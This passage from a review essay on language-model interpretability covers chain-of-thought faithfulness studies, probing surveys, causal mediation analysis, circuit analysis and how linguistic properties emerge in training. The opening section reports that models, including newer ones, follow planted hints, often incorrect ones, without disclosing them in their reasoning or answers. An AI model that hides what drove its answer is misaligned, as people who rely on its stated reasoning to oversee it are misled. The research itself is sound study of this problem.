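| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9 |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3 |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 89.4 |

Models trained to reason at length do better on this test, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). But the figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because studies usually use another language model to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

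Reasoning models often write a long draft, the "thinking", before a shorter answer for the user, and it also matters which of the two one reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the thinking mentioned the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. The study identified mentions by keyword, so some may not acknowledge that the hint was decisive.

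In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper. They object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since a short text cannot list everything that affected a computation spread over a whole network. They tested three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, a sizeable minority of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected some of the answers.

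Zaman and Srivastava also drew many samples per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples hardly raised this chance for hints hidden in metadata or in black squares next to the right option. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is not a false statement, but a person who relies on a single chain of thought gains little if only another sample would have mentioned the hint. Their test with three dots shows that the text affects the answer, but not that it gives the real reasons.

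Other studies look inside the model. Jia and colleagues applied gradient saliency to whole passages to measure how much of the answer's sensitivity falls on the prompt and how much on the reasoning. Of the two models tested, Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints more often and also depended less on the prompt by this measure. Another of their measures ranked the models in the opposite order, and two models are too few to validate any of the measures. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports an intervention on concepts present in a model's internal values both when it predicts the answer and when it writes the reasoning. Removing these concepts lowered the probability of the answer, and keeping only them largely restored it. In those experiments, the reasoning overlapped with what the model used to predict the answer.

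Anthropic had reported that hint tests no longer worked on its newer models because the models had stopped following hints. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on thirty models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so comparatively often and rarely disclosed it. Every model was more open about incorrect hints than correct ones, with a median gap of about 34 points. This may be partly because a model can mention a correct hint and then solve the problem properly.

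The project could not reproduce Chen and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, rated R1's reasoning as far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported, while the older Claude 3 Opus came close to their figure on the same transcripts. It is impossible to tell which judge is right without correct labels.

Many researchers still treat a model's written reasoning as a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought reasoning. By its classification, 21.7% relied on the reasoning as an account of the model's computation, either in their method or in a safety argument. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

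Outsiders cannot test the original reasoning text of the newest closed models. The GPT and Gemini models in Redwood Research's study, and the most recent Claude models, showed only a summary of it. Such a summary is a post-hoc explanation by Danilevsky and colleagues' definition, and it can leave out a hint that appears in the full reasoning.

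## What the surveys left out

Some of the gaps in the surveys were deliberate. In a footnote, Belinkov lists three papers that intervene in language models without a probe as outside the scope of his survey: the studies of number units in an LSTM and of neurons in translation models, both described earlier, and a 2020 study of gender bias. He co-wrote the translation and gender bias studies. Rogers and colleagues chose to cover a single family of models, and they name several fine-tuning topics they skip, such as automated curriculum learning.

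Other gaps reflected a lack of research. Belinkov and Glass complained that most work was on English, so they had few studies of other languages to review. Neither their survey nor the primer has a section on how linguistic knowledge develops during training, and neither explains the omission.

### English and BERT

Later reviews measured the imbalance. In *Holmes* (2024), Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues searched about 28,000 papers published between 2015 and August 2023 and found 274 that probed language models for linguistic properties. Together these studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but very few of the possible combinations. Researchers had tried 72% of the tasks on BERT and 42% on RoBERTa. They had tested only 23% of the models on part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task. Recent large models such as Llama 2 were almost absent.

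Graichen and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on syntax, where BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results they collected. This is compatible with the 72% figure, which counts a task as covered if anyone has tried it on BERT even once. English appeared in 91% of the articles, usually as the only language. Models that process text from left to right, as chat systems do, dominated the later years, but only 13% of the articles compared them with models that process text in both directions.

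Studying English affects which questions people ask. English verbs and nouns have few endings, so researchers who study English have little reason to look for the parts of a model that process them. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues knew of no work on morphological information in BERT's attention heads.

Testing mainly on languages with plentiful digital resources makes models look better than they are in most languages. Graichen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 1,500 accuracy scores from 113 languages, using a scale of how much digital material and software each language has. Accuracy was about 6.5 percentage points higher with each step up the scale. The coverage of 113 languages is less impressive than it sounds, because a single study supplied 77% of the results on agreement.

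The focus on BERT is harder to correct for. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, while GPT-3, which the primer already mentioned, has 175 billion, about 1,600 times as many. GPT-3 also reads only from left to right. Graichen and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the amount of training data, left-to-right models scored about nine points lower on the BLiMP grammar test than models that read in both directions. However, all the models in their collection with more than a billion parameters read only from left to right, so these data can't show whether the difference persists at that size.

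Waldis and colleagues tried to fill the gap by probing 59 models on 208 datasets. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, bidirectional models won 52% of their comparisons with other models, and left-to-right models won 21%. Even Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT at tagging 20 very common words.

This result is weaker evidence about grammatical ability than it seems. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but a reader can tell only from the words after it. A left-to-right model computes its vector for "man" before it processes those words, and it may work out the structure later, at "boats". A probe applied only to the vector for "man" will miss this. Waldis and colleagues also probed only the last layer, although syntax was easiest to decode from BERT's middle layers. Their benchmark, built to correct the narrowness of earlier work, is entirely in English.

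### Causal mediation analysis

The gender bias study in Belinkov's footnote, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), brought a method from medical statistics into NLP. It treated single neurons and attention heads as *mediators* between a model's input and its output. In medicine, if a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug may affect their health both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator.

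Their main subject was GPT-2, a left-to-right model. Given "The nurse said that", it continued with "he" with a probability of 3.1% and with "she" with a probability of 22.4%. The measure of bias is the ratio of the two:

$$y = \frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

A value of 1 would mean no preference. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through a particular neuron, they combined the two sentences with the neuron's values from each:

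| Run | Sentence | Value of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The nurse said that | As for "nurse" |
| Total effect | The man said that | As for "man" |
| Direct effect | The man said that | Held as for "nurse" |
| Indirect effect | The nurse said that | Set as for "man" |

Each effect is the proportional change from the baseline. The total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. If setting one neuron to its "man" value raised the ratio for the nurse sentence from 0.14 to a hypothetical 0.21, that neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5.

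The method uses no classifier, so it avoids the objection that a probe may have learned the task itself. A researcher can also run the same sentence under both conditions, whereas a doctor in a drug trial cannot give the same patient the drug and withhold it at the same time.

Vig and colleagues report that much of the effect was concentrated in a small part of the network. Some components amplified each other's effects, while others worked fairly independently. The total effect was roughly the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised them because the network is not linear. These patterns held in all three left-to-right models they tested, and less clearly in three models that fill gaps in text.

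They also found larger effects in larger models and suggested that these models may absorb more bias from their training data. Another possible explanation is that larger models associate "the man" with "he" more strongly, which would also increase the total effect but reflects ordinary English rather than a prejudice about nurses. If the ratio for "man" doubled to 26.2 and the ratio for "nurse" stayed at 0.14, the total effect would double to about 186.

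Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues applied mediation analysis to subject-verb agreement in 2021 and found that models used similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures. Belinkov and Glass had suggested in 2018 that causal inference might help show how encoded properties affect a model's output. Belinkov's survey of probing discusses several studies that use a probe to test such effects, but it mentions mediation analysis only in the footnote.

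### Circuits, and a second community

Mediation analysis measures how much a component matters. In *circuit analysis*, researchers also try to work out what each component does and which others feed into it. A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers usually look for it by copying values between runs on paired sentences, as in mediation analysis. They keep the components and connections that affect the answer, then replace everything else with uninformative values to test whether the parts they kept are enough to produce the behaviour.

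The best-known example in language is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traces this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to stop later heads from attending to "John", and the later heads then copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, other heads partly compensated, an example of the redundancy that can make ablation misleading.

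Researchers have found circuits for grammar too. According to Graichen and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B that works in both English and Spanish. When they pushed the relevant values for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural.

A circuit found on one sentence pattern may not explain other patterns, and finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search in 2023. On a task about comparing years, their program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

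Most of the surveys came too early for this research, but timing is only part of the explanation. Circuit analysis began with image models, and much of the early work on language appeared outside NLP conferences. The 2021 paper that set out the framework for transformers, for example, came out on the website of the AI company Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how a separate "mechanistic interpretability" community formed alongside the older one in NLP. They distinguish four meanings of the word "mechanistic":

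- in a narrow technical sense, research that makes causal claims about how a model works
- in a broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals
- in a narrow cultural sense, the work of the new community
- in a broad cultural sense, all interpretability research, including that of NLP researchers who have adopted the label.

Most of the studies in the 2019 survey's section on linguistic information were mechanistic in the broad technical sense, though few were in the narrow sense.

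The division still affects what reviews cover. Graichen and colleagues exclude blog posts, reasoning that their findings often also appear in peer-reviewed venues. That rule is reasonable for NLP but works less well for a community that publishes much of its work on its own websites.

### How properties arise during training

Nearly all the studies in the surveys examined finished models. The primer's long section "Training BERT" is about making training faster or better. Rogers and colleagues come closest to the origin of BERT's knowledge when they ask how much pre-training contributes. On some tasks, a BERT fine-tuned from random weights did as well as or better than a pre-trained BERT with frozen weights. They conclude that pre-training usually helps, but that its exact contribution needs more research.

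In his survey, Belinkov cites a 2021 finding by Zhang and colleagues that models need less text to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode commonsense knowledge, and he notes a lack of similar experiments. Comparing finished models trained on different amounts of text shows how much data a property requires, but not when the property appears within one training run or what has to come before it.

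To study how a model changes during training, researchers need copies of it saved along the way, which few developers published. The Pythia models of 2023 were designed partly for this purpose, with 154 saved versions of each model.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, followed BERT's attention heads through pre-training. The heads that track grammatical relations, which Clark and colleagues had described in the finished model, appeared abruptly as the model's prediction error fell steeply. Performance on grammatical tests improved afterwards. This order alone did not show that the heads caused the improvement, so Chen and colleagues also trained models with a penalty that suppressed this kind of attention. Those models did not develop the same grammatical abilities. Suppressing this attention only briefly, early in training, produced a better final model.

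The experiment suppresses a head's function during training to test whether the model needed the head in order to learn. The primer's evidence came from pruning heads from a finished BERT, which tests only whether the model still needs them, and the two results can differ.

Studies that track how models develop during training are no longer rare. Graichen and colleagues classified 140 of their 337 articles as mechanistic, and many of these track development, although studies of finished models are clearly more common. Graichen and colleagues still ask for more attention to how syntactic knowledge emerges.

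### Did the findings change anything?

Belinkov raises the hope that probing would suggest ways to improve models and says there are "few such successful examples". He gives four:

- Probing and other methods had shown that lower layers deal with local phenomena. Cao and colleagues therefore built a question-answering model whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately, so that a system can process passages in advance.
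- An analysis of redundant neurons and layers led to a cheaper way of adapting models to new tasks.
- A study of phonetic information in a speech recogniser partly motivated others to train its middle layers on phonetic labels.
- Probing results could help people choose which translation model to use for a given language.

Belinkov co-wrote the analyses behind the last three examples, so the list provides little evidence of how far probing influenced other groups. The examples are also indirect, because probing was one of several methods in the first two, and the fourth is a suggestion about how to use the results.

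The primer has a few more examples, mostly from the study of attention. Gong and colleagues noticed that attention patterns are similar in higher and lower layers, so they trained a shallow BERT and copied its parameters into the deeper layers, which made training up to 25% faster. Raganato and colleagues fixed some attention patterns of a translation model in advance, since earlier analysis had shown which ones it would learn anyway. Knowledge about syntax was less useful. When Glavaš and Vulić gave models extra training in parsing, their performance on other tasks changed little.

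Waldis and colleagues compared how often probing studies cite each other with how often other papers cite them. Only 16 of the 274 studies had more than 200 citations from other papers. They conclude that other fields have paid limited attention to the subject, although the average ratio was 0.1, which means that a typical study had roughly ten citations from other papers for every one from a probing study. Judging by these figures, a few studies became widely known, and probing researchers seldom built on one another's work.

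In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) made a more thorough study of how interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of NLP. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around the ACL and EMNLP conferences of 2018 to 2023, collected questionnaire responses from 138 people in NLP, and read and labelled 556 papers. Interpretability and analysis papers were well cited outside their own area. Respondents considered the work important and said they used its findings and terms. Many new methods built on its findings, but the most influential papers from other areas tended to cite interpretability research without being driven by it.

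This evidence suggests that analysis gave NLP researchers concepts and some ideas for new methods, but did not determine the main developments of these years, such as much larger models. The questionnaire results probably overstate the influence of analysis somewhat, since people who value interpretability had more reason to respond.

### The same methods in a new order

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, reorganise the field around causal mediation. Belinkov is the last of the 13 authors, so he has now helped to produce three classifications: the themes of 2019, the division into structure and behaviour of 2020, and this one. Mueller and colleagues ask which part of the network a study changes. For a mediator $z$ and some measure $m$ of the output, the indirect effect is

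$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $z_1$ is the mediator's normal value for the input $x$ and $z_2$ is the value that the researcher sets. The new value can come from another sentence, as in the study of gender bias. It can also be an average over many sentences, or zero. The formula therefore covers ablation too, so methods that the 2019 survey had put in its leftover section are now at the centre.

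Arranging studies by mediator shows a trade-off between how easy a component is to test and how much the result explains. Whole layers are easy to test, since BERT-base has only twelve, but a layer contains so much that the result explains little. Single neurons are more precise, but a concept may involve several of them, and a layer with 768 neurons has $2^{768}$ possible groups. A direction that combines many neurons may match a human concept better, but researchers need a tool such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder to find it, and must then check that the model uses what the tool found. The 2019 themes grouped studies of layers, neurons and directions together under linguistic information.

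A reader can look up studies of tense or word order in the supplementary tables of Belinkov and Glass, but a classification by mediator separates two studies of tense if one changes neurons and the other changes a layer. It also has no natural place for methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Mueller and colleagues mention changes to the input mainly as an earlier stage of the field.

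*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses a simpler scheme, dividing research on syntax into behavioural, probing and interventional studies. Graichen and colleagues adopt this scheme but call the last group "mechanistic" and broaden it to include any study of a model's internal dynamics. The table classifies some familiar methods by each review's definitions.

| Method | Belinkov and Glass | Mueller and colleagues | Graichen and colleagues |
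|---|---|---|---|
| Training a probe on a layer | Linguistic information | Correlational, so only a first step | Probing |
| Setting a neuron to zero | Other methods | Neuron as mediator | Mechanistic |
| Plotting attention weights | Visualization | Correlational | Mechanistic |
| Comparing minimal pairs | Challenge sets | No mediator | Behavioural |
| Changing a word to fool the model | Adversarial examples | Intervention on the input | Behavioural |

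The change of name affects how readers interpret the totals. About 64 articles (19%) use interventions. Even if all of these were among the 140 mechanistic studies, more than half of the mechanistic studies would still be purely observational. Graichen and colleagues report that 79% of the 140 found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, but a reader who takes "mechanistic" to mean "causal" will think this evidence is stronger than it is.

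Probing still appears in the newest reviews. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) survey research on how large language models encode linguistic properties, concentrating on studies that use probing classifiers.
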